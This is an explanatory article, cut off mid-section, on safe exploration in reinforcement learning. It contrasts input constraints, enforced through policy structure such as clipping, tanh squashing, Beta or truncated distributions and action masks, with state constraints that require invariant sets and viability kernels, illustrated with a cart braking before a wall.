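# Input constraints and state constraints in safe exploration: what each can guarantee while a system is still learning

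## Learning on a system that must not fail

Safe exploration is the problem, studied in reinforcement learning and control theory, of how a controller can learn by trial and error on a real machine when some errors would wreck the machine or hurt someone nearby. Engineers can limit such a controller in two ways. An input constraint limits what the controller does to the machine, such as how hard a motor may push. A state constraint limits what happens to the machine, such as where a vehicle may go. The two usually appear together in a specification, where they look much alike. Engineers can enforce an input constraint without knowing anything about the machine, but to enforce a state constraint they must know how the machine responds.

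### The vocabulary

The state of a system is the set of variables that describe it at one moment, completely enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the next state. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. The input is what the controller applies at each step, such as a force or a voltage; reinforcement learning researchers call it an action. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and input, x' = f(x, u). Most real systems also have some noise, so the same input in the same state does not always lead to the same next state.

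A policy is a rule π that gives an input for each state, u = π(x). Learning usually changes numbers inside this rule, called parameters, which may be two gains in a simple formula or millions of weights in a neural network. The policy class is the set of policies given by all possible parameter values. If every policy in the class has some property, the controller has it before, during and after learning, however badly the learning goes.

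A trajectory is the sequence of states visited and inputs applied when a policy runs on a system from some starting state. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, defines safety as a property of trajectories, so it makes little sense to call a policy safe without specifying the system and the starting states. For example, a driving policy that is harmless on a dry road may be lethal on ice.

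The last term is reward, a number for each step that measures how desirable the input applied is in the current state. The aim is a policy that maximizes expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted to count for less.

### Why a learner has to try things

If engineers know a system's dynamics, they can look for a good policy by calculation, without running the system, which is the subject of optimal control. Reinforcement learning addresses the same problem when the dynamics f are unknown, so the learner has to rely on data from the system. It can act on what its data already favour, or it can explore by applying inputs that look worse, and may be unsafe, to find out what they do. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes this dilemma as a long-standing obstacle to safety during learning.

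Most algorithms explore at random. Randomness ensures that the learner eventually tries every input and can tell which are best, but Berkenkamp points out that it also makes a safety violation likely along the way. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm might flail about and hit someone working beside it. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, as the announcement acknowledges, but barriers help less when a system has to work in many different settings.

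Another option is to train in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, accept that a good enough simulator, or a large enough set of recorded data, removes the need for safe exploration. But they argue that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have either, because the physics is complex and data for the specific task are scarce. A policy trained in simulation that keeps learning on the real machine still encounters conditions outside the region known to be safe.

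### A safe result and a safe way of getting there

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives a widely used definition, in which the learner must respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers two very different requirements. An engineer may accept crashes during training and want only the finished policy to be safe, or may need every policy that runs on the system to be safe, including the clumsy early ones. Only the second, stricter requirement is safe exploration, and Yang and colleagues call it the essential difference from safe reinforcement learning in general.

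Yang and colleagues also assume that a trial, once begun, runs until the task is finished, so the learner cannot explore freely and halt just before anything bad happens. This seems the right assumption for any system with momentum, since a car travelling at 100 km/h cannot be paused while the learner chooses the next input.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, put the asymmetry between performance and safety into a formula. Learning runs over N episodes, with a policy πₙ in episode n. For each episode they take the gap in expected reward between πₙ and the best policy that meets the constraint, and they add up the gaps. The learner should keep this sum, called the cumulative regret, small, but it need not be zero, so early policies may perform poorly. The safety constraint is a separate condition on πₙ for every n from 1 to N. A good episode later cannot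 make up for an unsafe one now. (Their constraint caps the expected total cost of an episode, which is a looser promise than never entering a forbidden state.)

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend reporting three measurements for algorithms tested on Safety Gym: how well the final policy does its task, how well it satisfies the constraints, and the average safety cost over the whole of training. An algorithm can do very well on the first two and still have a very high average safety cost. Penalties are a common cause. Suppose a designer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision. If the penalty is well chosen, the best policy avoids collisions, but a learner that starts with no other information finds out about the penalty by colliding.

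Avoiding the first collision requires some knowledge from outside the learning process. If engineers can assume nothing about the system, Berkenkamp observes, the very first input may violate the constraints. They need at least a safe starting point, such as an initial policy known to be safe from the initial state. This policy does not need to be useful in any other way. A car learning to drive fast around a track could begin by standing still or by creeping along the middle of the lane. Berkenkamp's flying robot begins by hovering. Once it has some data, it flies slowly enough to stop in time for any obstacle it detects, and it flies fast only when it has learned about its surroundings.

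According to Berkenkamp, the initial policy typically comes with a guarantee for only a small region, and the best safe trajectory runs outside it, so assuming such a policy does not assume the answer. The learner still has to extend the region step by step, and may have to practise manoeuvres that earn little reward, such as returning to the region. Wendl and colleagues report that methods with proofs of safety often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while methods that do scale typically fail to stay safe as they learn.

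All of this assumes that someone can specify what must not happen. Berkenkamp distinguishes unknown dynamics from a badly specified objective, where the designers often do not know how to quantify safety and a perfect model of the system would not help. Input and state constraints address unknown dynamics.

### A cart and a wall

A cart rolling towards a wall is about the simplest system that shows how input constraints and state constraints differ. The cart is d metres from the wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. Every second, the controller sets an acceleration a between −2 and 2 m/s² and holds it for that second. Positive values speed the cart up towards the wall, while negative values slow it down and, once it has stopped, back it away.

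The state is the pair (d, v) and the input is a. Under constant acceleration the cart covers v + a/2 metres in one second, so the dynamics are

d' = d − v − a/2

v' = v + a

A cart is 10 metres away and moving at 3 m/s. If it brakes with a = −1, it covers 2.5 metres in the next second and is then 7.5 metres away, moving at 2 m/s.

The input constraint is −2 ≤ a ≤ 2, and the state constraint is d ≥ 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the state constraint applies only at whole seconds, although a cart that reverses direction within a second could touch the wall between checks.

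Control engineers call this system a double integrator, because the input changes the speed and the speed changes the position. It is a standard test case. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), for example, uses one with accelerations between −10 and 10 and an upper limit on position. Holding the input constant between steps is also ordinary practice, as Brunke and colleagues note, since digital controllers measure and act at intervals.

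To make this a learning problem, suppose the reward is higher the sooner the cart comes to rest close to the wall. A simple policy class is a = k₁d − k₂v, clipped to the range [−2, 2]. The first term drives the cart forward while the wall is far away, the second brakes it when it is fast, and the learner adjusts the gains k₁ and k₂. The reward favours stopping near the wall, which is also where the cart can fail. This is common in practice, as in racing, where the racing line runs along the edge of the track.

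### Two kinds of constraint

In a review that tries to give control theory and reinforcement learning a common language, Brunke and colleagues sort safety constraints into three types. State constraints define the set of safe operating states, such as positions within the lane for a self-driving car. Input constraints express limits such as those of the actuators (the motors and brakes that carry out commands). The third type guarantees stability, for example that a robot's motion converges to a desired path.

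Stability and satisfying a state constraint are different properties, and neither implies the other, as Berkenkamp also remarks. In the cart's equations the wall is just the number zero, so a stable policy could send the cart through the wall to d = −1 before bringing it back to settle at d = 0. A cart that moves back and forth forever between 5 and 10 metres satisfies the state constraint even though it never settles.

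Brunke and colleagues add that input constraints are typically hard, meaning that they hold at every step, while state constraints may be soft, meaning that the controller is penalized for violations but may still commit them. They present this as a fact about practice, and a likely reason is how a designer can enforce each kind.

Berkenkamp defines a set X of permitted states and a set U of permitted inputs. A trajectory is safe only if every state it visits lies in X and every input applied lies in U. Berkenkamp writes that a designer can typically meet the input constraint by structuring a parameterized policy so that its range, the set of all outputs it can produce, lies inside U. Meeting the state constraint, however, is equivalent to making X positive invariant under the policy, which means that a system starting anywhere in X must stay in X forever.

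The input condition requires π(x) to lie in U for every state x. It does not involve the dynamics f, so a designer can check it from the policy alone, before the machine is switched on. Positive invariance of the set X depends on both π and f. If the floor under the cart changes, X may stop being invariant even though the range of the policy stays the same.

A policy can obey the input constraint and still crash the cart. Because of the cut-off, every choice of k₁ and k₂ obeys the constraint, including k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0. With those values, a cart that starts at rest 10 metres away accelerates at full power towards the wall and hits it.

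Having the controller check at each step that the next state is also permitted is not enough either. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as present actions that appear to violate nothing but can still steer a system to where failure is unavoidable. If the cart is 6 metres from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and coasts for one second (a = 0), it ends up 2 metres away at the same speed. Both states satisfy d ≥ 0, and the input is well within its range. But in the next second, even the hardest permitted braking carries the cart 3 metres, one metre past the wall. Had it braked at full strength a second earlier, it would have stopped with 2 metres to spare.

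A designer can guarantee, before any learning starts, that the cart will never accelerate or brake harder than 2 m/s². Yet the collision became certain during the second of coasting, when the cart violated neither the input constraint nor the state constraint. This raises the question of when a guarantee about inputs also guarantees something about states.

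## Input constraints: limiting what the policy can output

The guarantee behind an input constraint has a short proof. Let π_θ be a policy with parameters θ, designed so that π_θ(x) lies in the permitted set U for every state x and every value of θ. At step t, the controller measures the state x_t and applies the input that the policy gives for x_t and the current parameters θ_t. This input lies in U because the condition holds for every state and every parameter value.

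The proof holds for any dynamics and any value of θ_t, whether that value comes from random initialization, a year's training or a bug in the learning code. It also holds when the sensor is noisy, because a wrong measurement is still a value of x. If the policy draws its inputs at random, every possible draw must satisfy the condition. It is not enough for the mean to lie in U.

The proof assumes that the machine receives exactly what the policy outputs, and most of the hard cases below concern that assumption. A more immediate problem is that a neural network's raw output can be any number. Designers can restrict it to U in several ways, which all give the same guarantee but affect learning quite differently.

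### Clipping

The simplest method replaces any number outside the limits with the nearest limit. For the cart, whose acceleration must stay between −2 and 2, a raw output of 5 becomes 2. If the policy has no randomness, a small change in its parameters still gives an acceleration of 2, so the result provides no information about which way to adjust them.

Most learners that choose from a continuous range draw their inputs from a Gaussian whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are set by the network. If μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, then 31% of draws exceed 2, and the controller applies exactly 2 in each of those cases. The distribution of inputs applied to the cart is therefore a Gaussian cut off at 2, with a tall spike at that value.

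This matters for policy gradient methods, which make inputs more likely if they turned out well. Each draw u moves the parameters in proportion to Q(x, u) · ∇ log π(u|x), where Q is the expected total reward after applying u in state x. The gradient ∇ log π(u|x), called the score, is the direction that makes u more likely. For the mean of a Gaussian, the score is (u − μ)/σ². In the example, a draw of 2.1 has a score of 0.6 and a draw of 3.5 has a score of 2.0, although the cart received an acceleration of 2 both times and behaved identically.

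*Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chou, Maturana and Scherer, 2017) argues that input limits bias the gradient of a Gaussian policy. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), on a legged robot that rides a skateboard, restates the argument. The update combines the log-probability gradient of the unclipped sample with the value of the clipped one. This mismatch shifts the policy towards inputs beyond the limit, so more samples fall outside it and the effect grows stronger.

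Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, reached a different conclusion. They treat clipping as part of the environment, so the next state and the reward depend only on the clipped action. Q is then constant beyond each limit, the mismatch disappears, and the usual gradient estimate is correct on average, though noisier than it needs to be. This seems the better account of the usual set-up, but it needs modifying when the reward also penalizes the unclipped action.

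They fix this by giving all draws beyond a limit the same score, the gradient of the log-probability of landing anywhere beyond it. In the cart example, every draw above 2 gets a score of 1.14, the average of the scores it replaces. Fujita and Maeda tested the correction on ten simulated control tasks with the popular algorithms PPO and TRPO, running each combination 50 times. Going by their p-values, it significantly improved learning over a million steps on seven tasks with PPO and four with TRPO (they report three and seven in the text). *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to a wider class of distributions and proves a stronger reduction in noise.

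A policy trained with a gradient that is correct on average can still end up choosing mostly commands near their limits. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PPO with a clipped Gaussian to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. Every muscle command satisfied the input constraint of lying between 0 and 1, but 89% of them ended up within 0.05 of a limit. With the randomness switched off, the figure was still 84%, because 82% of the Gaussian means lay outside the permitted range.

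### Squashing

A smoother method, called squashing, passes the raw output z through the function tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either. For the cart, u = 2·tanh(z) always lies between −2 and 2. Unlike clipping, squashing never maps two different raw outputs to the same input in exact arithmetic, so the learner can calculate the probability density of the input it applied.

The drawback is that the curve flattens near the limit. At z = 0 its slope is 2, but at z = 3, where u = 1.99, the slope is only 0.02. Algorithms that send the gradient back through tanh multiply it by this slope, so learning slows there. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used algorithm that relies on tanh. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) reports that 46% of draws from a trained SAC policy fell where the slope of tanh was below 0.05.

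*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) tested how much harm this does on a cart very similar to the one here, with accelerations between −1 and 1. The task was to come almost to rest near a target as fast as possible. The best policy accelerates fully one way and then fully the other, so its output is always at a limit, which should be the worst case for tanh. Standard SAC took 31.6 steps on average, against 30.3 for the best reference controller. Shamass then added a term to restore the lost gradient. The new policy used near-maximum acceleration in 99% of steps but reached the target in only 2% of trials, because it never learned when to switch direction.

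Shamass explains that a small slope scales down everything that passes through tanh, so it slows learning without changing where the learner ends up. The added term does change where it ends up. This evidence comes from one small task, and results from a driving simulator were less clear, but it suggests that the flattening is often less of a problem than it looks.

He and colleagues found that tanh alone did not stop commands from crowding at the limits either. Many algorithms give the learner a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out its draws are, to keep it exploring. If the algorithm measures entropy before tanh, the bonus keeps pushing σ up and does not keep the mean away from the limits. With that bonus, 71% of muscle commands were near a limit, compared with 30% with no bonus and 19% with entropy measured after tanh, which pulls the mean inwards.

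Researchers still disagree about whether to squash actions with tanh. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) calls tanh crucial for one of its policies, which often failed to train when clipping held many draws at the limits. *FastDSAC* (2026), on humanoid walking, drops tanh because of vanishing gradients and bounds only the mean of the Gaussian. If the mean is at a limit of 2, half of all draws exceed it, so the policy's structure no longer guarantees that actions stay within the limits, and a later component has to clip them.

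### Distributions with built-in limits

A designer can also choose a distribution that has no values outside the limits. Chou and colleagues proposed the Beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, p and q. The cart's controller would draw y from it and apply u = 4y − 2, which ranges from −2 to 2. With p = 7 and q = 1, the mean of y is 7/8 and the mean acceleration is 1.5, as in the Gaussian example. The action needs no clipping, so the ordinary policy gradient applies unchanged. Chou and colleagues tested the Beta distribution with the algorithms TRPO and ACER and reported faster learning and higher scores than with Gaussians.

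*SOMA* (2026) uses a Beta policy on a four-legged robot that manipulates stacks of objects. The Beta policy sends commands to a second, low-level policy, and these commands are limited to what the low-level policy can track.

The Beta distribution is less convenient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that gradients and log-probabilities can become delicate close to the limits. SAC also requires calculating how each draw would change if the parameters changed. This is easy for a Gaussian, where a draw is μ plus σ times a random number, but *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) had to use a more elaborate technique for the Beta distribution.

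A truncated Gaussian stays closer to the original bell curve. It cuts off the tails and raises the rest of the curve until the total probability is 1 again:

f(u) = φ((u − μ)/σ) / (σ · [Φ((h − μ)/σ) − Φ((l − μ)/σ)])

Here l and h are the lower and upper limits, φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ gives the area under it to the left of a point. For the cart, with μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, the bracket is 0.69, so the curve inside the limits is about 1.45 times as high as before. 5% of draws land within 0.1 of the upper limit, compared with 34% for the clipped Gaussian.

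*Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares all of these constructions in PPO on eight simulated tasks. It uses "bias" differently from Chou and colleagues, to mean a tendency to draw inputs at the limits whatever the task. Clipped Gaussians showed this bias strongly. On one running task with limits of ±1, the mean drifted as far as 3 to 5, where almost every draw is clipped to the same limit and σ has little effect. In several tasks, 10–30% of clipped inputs fell in the outermost 2% of the range, compared with around 0–2% for distributions with built-in limits.

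However, fewer inputs at the limits did not mean better performance. The table shows scores normalized over the eight tasks for two starting values of σ, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | Starting σ = 0.5 | Starting σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian | 0.609 | 0.373 |
| Clipped, with Fujita and Maeda's correction | 0.679 | 0.604 |
| Beta | 0.311 | not run |
| Gaussian squashed with tanh | 0.451 | 0.549 |
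| Truncated Gaussian | 0.554 | 0.435 |
| Truncated Gaussian, σ shrinking near the limits | 0.747 | 0.812 |

With the smaller starting σ, the Beta, squashed and plain truncated policies all did worse than simple clipping. Lee and colleagues suspect that these policies have the opposite bias, towards the middle of the range, which hurts performance when the task needs full power. Their fix, in the last row, shrinks σ as the mean approaches a limit, so the policy can settle there if it needs to.

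The Beta policy came last overall but had the best score on the humanoid task. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Petrazzini and Antonelo, also with PPO, in which Beta policies were more stable and performed better than Gaussian ones on a lunar lander and a racing car. The best construction evidently depends on the task. An engineer who needs only the input constraint can use any of them.

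### Fixed masks

Some controllers choose from a list of options instead of a continuous range. The network gives each option a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A mask removes prohibited options before this step, usually by replacing their logits with a huge negative number such as −10⁸. (The exponential of such a number is not exactly zero, but a computer rounds it to zero.)

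Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, noted that invalid action masking was common in game-playing systems but that nobody had justified it. Their worked example has four actions with equal logits, which for a cart could be accelerations of −2, 0, 2 and 4, where the designer prohibits 4. The mask raises the probability of each of the other three from 0.25 to 0.33. Suppose the controller draws −2 and earns a total reward of 1. Without the mask, the gradient is 0.75 for the logit of −2 and −0.25 for each of the others. With the mask, it is 0.67 for −2, −0.33 for 0 and for 2, and zero for 4.

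The mask either leaves each logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so Huang and Ontañón could prove that the gradient computed through the mask is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The learner has to use the masked probabilities both to sample actions and to compute the gradient. When Huang and Ontañón sampled from the masked probabilities but computed the gradient from the unmasked ones, the policy changed far more between updates.

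In a strategy game, they also compared penalties with masks that changed with the state of the game. With masks, the learner earned an average reward of 40 on maps of every size. With penalties for invalid choices, it never averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. When a learner keeps getting poor results from "descend the stairs" where there are no stairs, it becomes less likely to choose that option everywhere, because all states share the same network. By the time it reaches a staircase, it almost never tries to descend. This problem does not arise with a fixed mask, because the prohibited option is never valid.

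The more important result for safety is that Huang and Ontañón's policy did not learn the limit that the mask enforced. When they removed the mask after training, the average reward on the largest map fell to 17, and the policy selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to predict which options are valid, and they use the prediction when no true mask is available. This lowers the score only slightly, from 43.9 to 43.2. But a learned mask depends on learned parameters and can be wrong, so the proof at the start of this section does not apply to it. The proof does apply to masks that people write by hand from their knowledge of the task, as in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), as long as the mask matches the limit they intended.

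### Rate limits and budgets

Some input limits do not fit the definition directly, because they depend on earlier inputs. Suppose the cart's acceleration may change by at most 1 m/s² from one step to the next, perhaps to protect the gearbox. No fixed set U can express this limit, but the controller can store its last input, u_prev, and restrict the next one to the range from max(−2, u_prev − 1) to min(2, u_prev + 1). This range always contains u_prev, so it is never empty, and any of the constructions above can keep the policy's output inside it.

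The controller has to remember a number for this, but it does not need a model of the cart, because it set that number itself. Fujita and Maeda's correction also applies here, because they allow the limits to vary with the state and their proof does not require the present state to contain everything relevant about the past.

A total budget works in much the same way. Suppose each acceleration a uses a² of a total budget of 12. The controller tracks the remaining budget b and never applies an acceleration larger than √b in either direction. It always has a permitted choice, because a = 0 uses none of the budget.

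The guarantee is as firm as the one for a fixed limit, but neither ensures that the cart avoids the wall. A cart that starts at rest 10 metres from the wall and accelerates at 2 m/s² for three seconds uses up all of its budget. It is then 1 metre from the wall, moving at 6 m/s, with no budget left for braking.

A controller subject to both limits has to plan ahead. After an acceleration of 2, the rate limit forces the next one to be at least 1, which uses at least another 1 of the budget, and only then can the cart coast. So the controller may apply 2 only if at least 5 remains in the budget. If it checks only for the 4 that the first input uses, it can end up with no permitted input. The cart that coasts too close to the wall has the same kind of problem, but here the controller can predict it by simple arithmetic on its own records.

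Mathematically, the last input and the remaining balance are extra state variables, and the limits on them are state constraints. These constraints are easy to enforce because the designer wrote the rule that updates the variables, so their dynamics are fully known and noise-free.

If the budget limits the mechanical work done on the cart, the amount used depends on how far the cart travels while the motor pushes. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second takes 2 joules per kilogram from rest, but 10 joules per kilogram if the cart is already moving at 4 m/s. To stay within the budget, the controller has to predict the cart's motion, which requires knowing the dynamics.

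### What the machine receives

Suppose a policy outputs 1.9, and the learning algorithm then adds random noise of 0.3 to explore. The cart receives 2.2, which exceeds the limit even though the policy's own outputs all lie inside U. Clipping after the noise is added, as the software's last step, prevents this.

The software cannot clip noise that arises in the motor's electronics. If the error never exceeds 0.2 in magnitude, an engineer can keep the applied input between −2 and 2 by restricting the policy's output to the range from −1.8 to 1.8. But someone has to determine the error bound for the machine, and Gaussian noise has no bound.

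After a fault, the input that the machine applies may have nothing to do with the one that the controller commands. If the motor jams at full power, the cart keeps accelerating even when the controller commands zero. The proof covers the commanded input, and it covers the applied input only if the two are equal. Training records can also differ from the applied input. He et al. point out that Stable-Baselines3, a popular software library, clips only the copy of the input that it sends to the machine and stores the unclipped draw for learning. The unclipped value is the right one for calculating the gradient, but it is not a reliable record of what the machine received.

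The cart's equations implicitly make a similar assumption, because they treat acceleration as the input. A real controller would command a voltage or, at best, a force. A force of 2 newtons accelerates a 1-kilogram cart at 2 m/s², but if unloading halves the total mass, the same force produces 4 m/s². A 2-newton limit on force is therefore an input constraint, provided the motor works, but whether the cart stays within 2 m/s² also depends on its load.

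How easily a designer can guarantee a constraint therefore depends on whether satisfying it involves dynamics that the learner does not know, not on whether it is labeled an input constraint or a state constraint. A rate limit on commands is easy to guarantee, even though it involves a stored state, the previous command. The limit on the cart's acceleration is hard to guarantee if the load is unknown, and so is the wall constraint.

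## State constraints: keeping every visited state inside a set

Suppose an engineer knows that the cart follows the two equations given earlier exactly, with no noise. Even then, checking that each state is permitted is not enough, as the coasting cart showed. The engineer needs a set of states that the cart never has to leave.

### Invariant sets and the viability kernel

A set is positive invariant under a given policy if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is control-invariant if every state in it has at least one permitted input that leads to a state in the set. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) explain in *On the Degree of Safety* that positive invariance, which they call forward invariance, is a property of a system under one particular controller, while control invariance requires only that a suitable controller exists.

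The cart's permitted set X contains all states with d ≥ 0. X is not control-invariant, because the cart that coasted to 2 metres at 4 m/s has no permitted input that keeps it in X. The set of states where the cart stands still at d ≥ 0 is control-invariant, since a = 0 keeps it there, but a learner confined to that set could never move the cart. The engineer therefore wants the largest control-invariant set inside X.

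There is a largest control-invariant set inside X because the union of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant. Any state in the union belongs to at least one of the original sets, and the controller can keep the system in that set. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to join small safe regions into larger ones. The union of all control-invariant sets inside X is called the viability kernel, and it contains exactly the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever.

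A state in X but outside the kernel satisfies the constraint now, but no choice of inputs can prevent a later violation. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call such states unviable and note that they lead to failure in finite time. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes them to bounded inputs. This is true of the cart, since with unlimited braking it could stop in any distance and every state short of the wall would be viable.

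With full braking of 2 m/s², a cart moving at v metres per second needs v²/4 metres to stop. At 6 m/s it needs 9 metres, so the state (9 m, 6 m/s) lies on the kernel's edge. If the cart brakes fully from there, it covers 5, 3 and 1 metres in successive seconds and stops at d = 0, which the constraint just allows. Full braking is the only input that keeps the cart in the kernel from that state. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) builds its constraints from such pairs of states and inputs. A cart at the same speed but 8.9 metres away will violate the constraint whatever input it applies.

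The kernel describes what the best possible controller could do, and a given policy may do much worse. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. This set always lies inside the kernel. A policy that never brakes harder than 1 m/s², for example, needs 18 metres to stop from 6 m/s, even if harder braking is possible.

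Hao and colleagues trained policies on an emergency-braking task with the same two state variables, distance and speed. They found the largest feasible set by simulating maximum braking from a dense grid of states, then tested five learning algorithms from 15 starting states. After 1,600 updates, the policies from their own algorithm and from CPO stopped in time from all 15. The policies from the other three algorithms, also designed to respect constraints, each failed to stop in time from at least one.

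### Computing the kernel by elimination

For the cart, the stopping distance gives the kernel directly, because braking as hard as possible is always the best way to avoid the wall. Most systems have no such formula, and engineers compute the kernel by elimination. They start with K₀ = X and, in each round, remove every state from which no permitted input leads to a state that is still in the set:

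K₍ₖ₊₁₎ = {x in Kₖ : f(x, u) is in Kₖ for some u in U}

After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the controller can satisfy the constraint for at least k more steps. The states that are never removed form the kernel.

On the cart, full braking changes the distance from d to d − v + 1 in one second. The first round therefore removes every state with d < v − 1. A state survives the second round if full braking leads to a state that survived the first. Since the new speed is v − 2, this requires d − v + 1 ≥ (v − 2) − 1, or d ≥ 2v − 4. In general, round k adds the condition d ≥ kv − k². The table shows the smallest distance, in metres, that survives at four speeds.

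| Rounds completed | 2 m/s | 4 m/s | 6 m/s | 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

At 6 m/s, the distance stops changing after three rounds, because the cart takes three seconds to stop. Faster carts need more rounds. (At speeds between these, the recursion gives slightly less than v²/4, for example 2 metres instead of 2.25 at 3 m/s, because the constraint applies only at whole seconds.)

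*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) notes that if a system has finitely many states, the recursion ends after at most as many rounds as there are states. Each round either removes at least one state or changes nothing, and the recursion stops when nothing changes.

With continuous states, the recursion may never end, and a state that survives every round may still be unsafe. One input might keep the system safe for ten steps and another for a hundred, while none keeps it safe forever. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that this cannot happen if X is closed (it includes its own boundary), the set of permitted inputs is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous. The cart meets all three conditions. Under them, the inputs that allow k safe steps from a surviving state form a non-empty, closed and bounded set, which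 can only shrink as k grows. A sequence of such sets always has at least one input in common, and that input leads to another surviving state.

### The cost of more state variables

The recursion is easy to state but takes a lot of computation to run. The usual method covers the state space with a grid and checks every point in each round. With 100 values per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of points by 100. The cart has two variables, so it needs 10,000 points. Engineers usually describe a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, by 12 variables, which would require 10²⁴ points.

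A grid also introduces errors, which can be dangerous. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that existing kernel algorithms typically give guarantees only in the limit as the spacing goes to zero. At any finite spacing, they may classify unsafe states as safe. For example, if the grid has a point every metre and the algorithm rounds to the nearest one, a cart at 8.6 metres and 6 m/s is treated as if it were at 9 metres and wrongly classified as safe.

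If the dynamics are linear and the sets have flat sides, engineers can work with the sets directly instead of using a grid. But *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (Villanueva and Houska, 2026) proves that even checking a proposed set is hard in general. The check is easy if the engineer has a list of the set's corners, since they only need to find a suitable input at each one. But a set described by inequalities can have too many corners to check. A cube in 20 dimensions needs only 40 inequalities but has more than a million corners.

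Roughly, coNP-complete means that a "no" answer has a short proof, but finding that proof can be very hard. Here the proof is a single state from which no permitted input leads back into the set. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Villanueva and Houska show that computing the largest control-invariant subset exactly is at least as hard.

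This is a worst-case result, and related problems can be much easier. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) computes invariant sets for uncertain linear systems with no input left to choose. It reports that going from 2 to 10 state variables affected computing time comparatively little, though the test timed only three rounds of the recursion. Fixing the policy in advance removes the search for a suitable input in every state, but the resulting set contains only the states from which that one policy can keep the system within the constraints, and it may be much smaller than the kernel.

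### Learning the kernel from recordings

Wang and Zhang's method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), runs the recursion on records of which state followed which instead of on a grid, and it needs no equations for the dynamics. In each round, a neural network learns to predict which states survive. A recorded step counts as a positive example if it involved no violation and ended in a state that survived the previous round.

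A state should be kept if even one input there is good, but most of the inputs recorded there may be bad. MoViL therefore gives positive examples extra weight in training and keeps a state if the estimated probability of a positive example is at least 10%. A state kept by mistake may still be removed in a later round, but removal is permanent and can cause the removal of other states that lead to the removed one. To reduce wrong removals, MoViL protects any recorded state that was followed by enough safe steps in the data.

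Wang and Zhang tested MoViL on a simulated car that moves at constant speed past a round obstacle and can only steer. Once the car is too close to the obstacle and pointing at it, no steering can prevent a collision. From 200,000 recorded steps, MoViL learned a set of safe states in about 46 seconds, using 20 to 23 rounds. They compared this set with a reference set computed from the known dynamics on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points, and the overlap of the two sets made up 99.3% of their union.

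MoViL also labeled 0.42% of the doomed states as safe. For a constraint that must never fail, this figure matters more than the 99.3%. A rival method called FISOR made no such errors in the test, but it rejected 5.5% of the safe states. Wang and Zhang prove that the learned set lies inside the true kernel under certain conditions, but one of these is a bound on the network's errors, which training does not provide. MoViL also needs recordings to learn from, and a learner that must gather them without accidents faces a harder problem.

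### What weaker brakes do to the kernel

Suppose an engineer cautiously limits the cart's braking to 1 m/s², so the permitted range is −1 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. Any policy that obeys the new limit also obeys the old one, so tightening an input constraint can never cause a violation of the original constraint.

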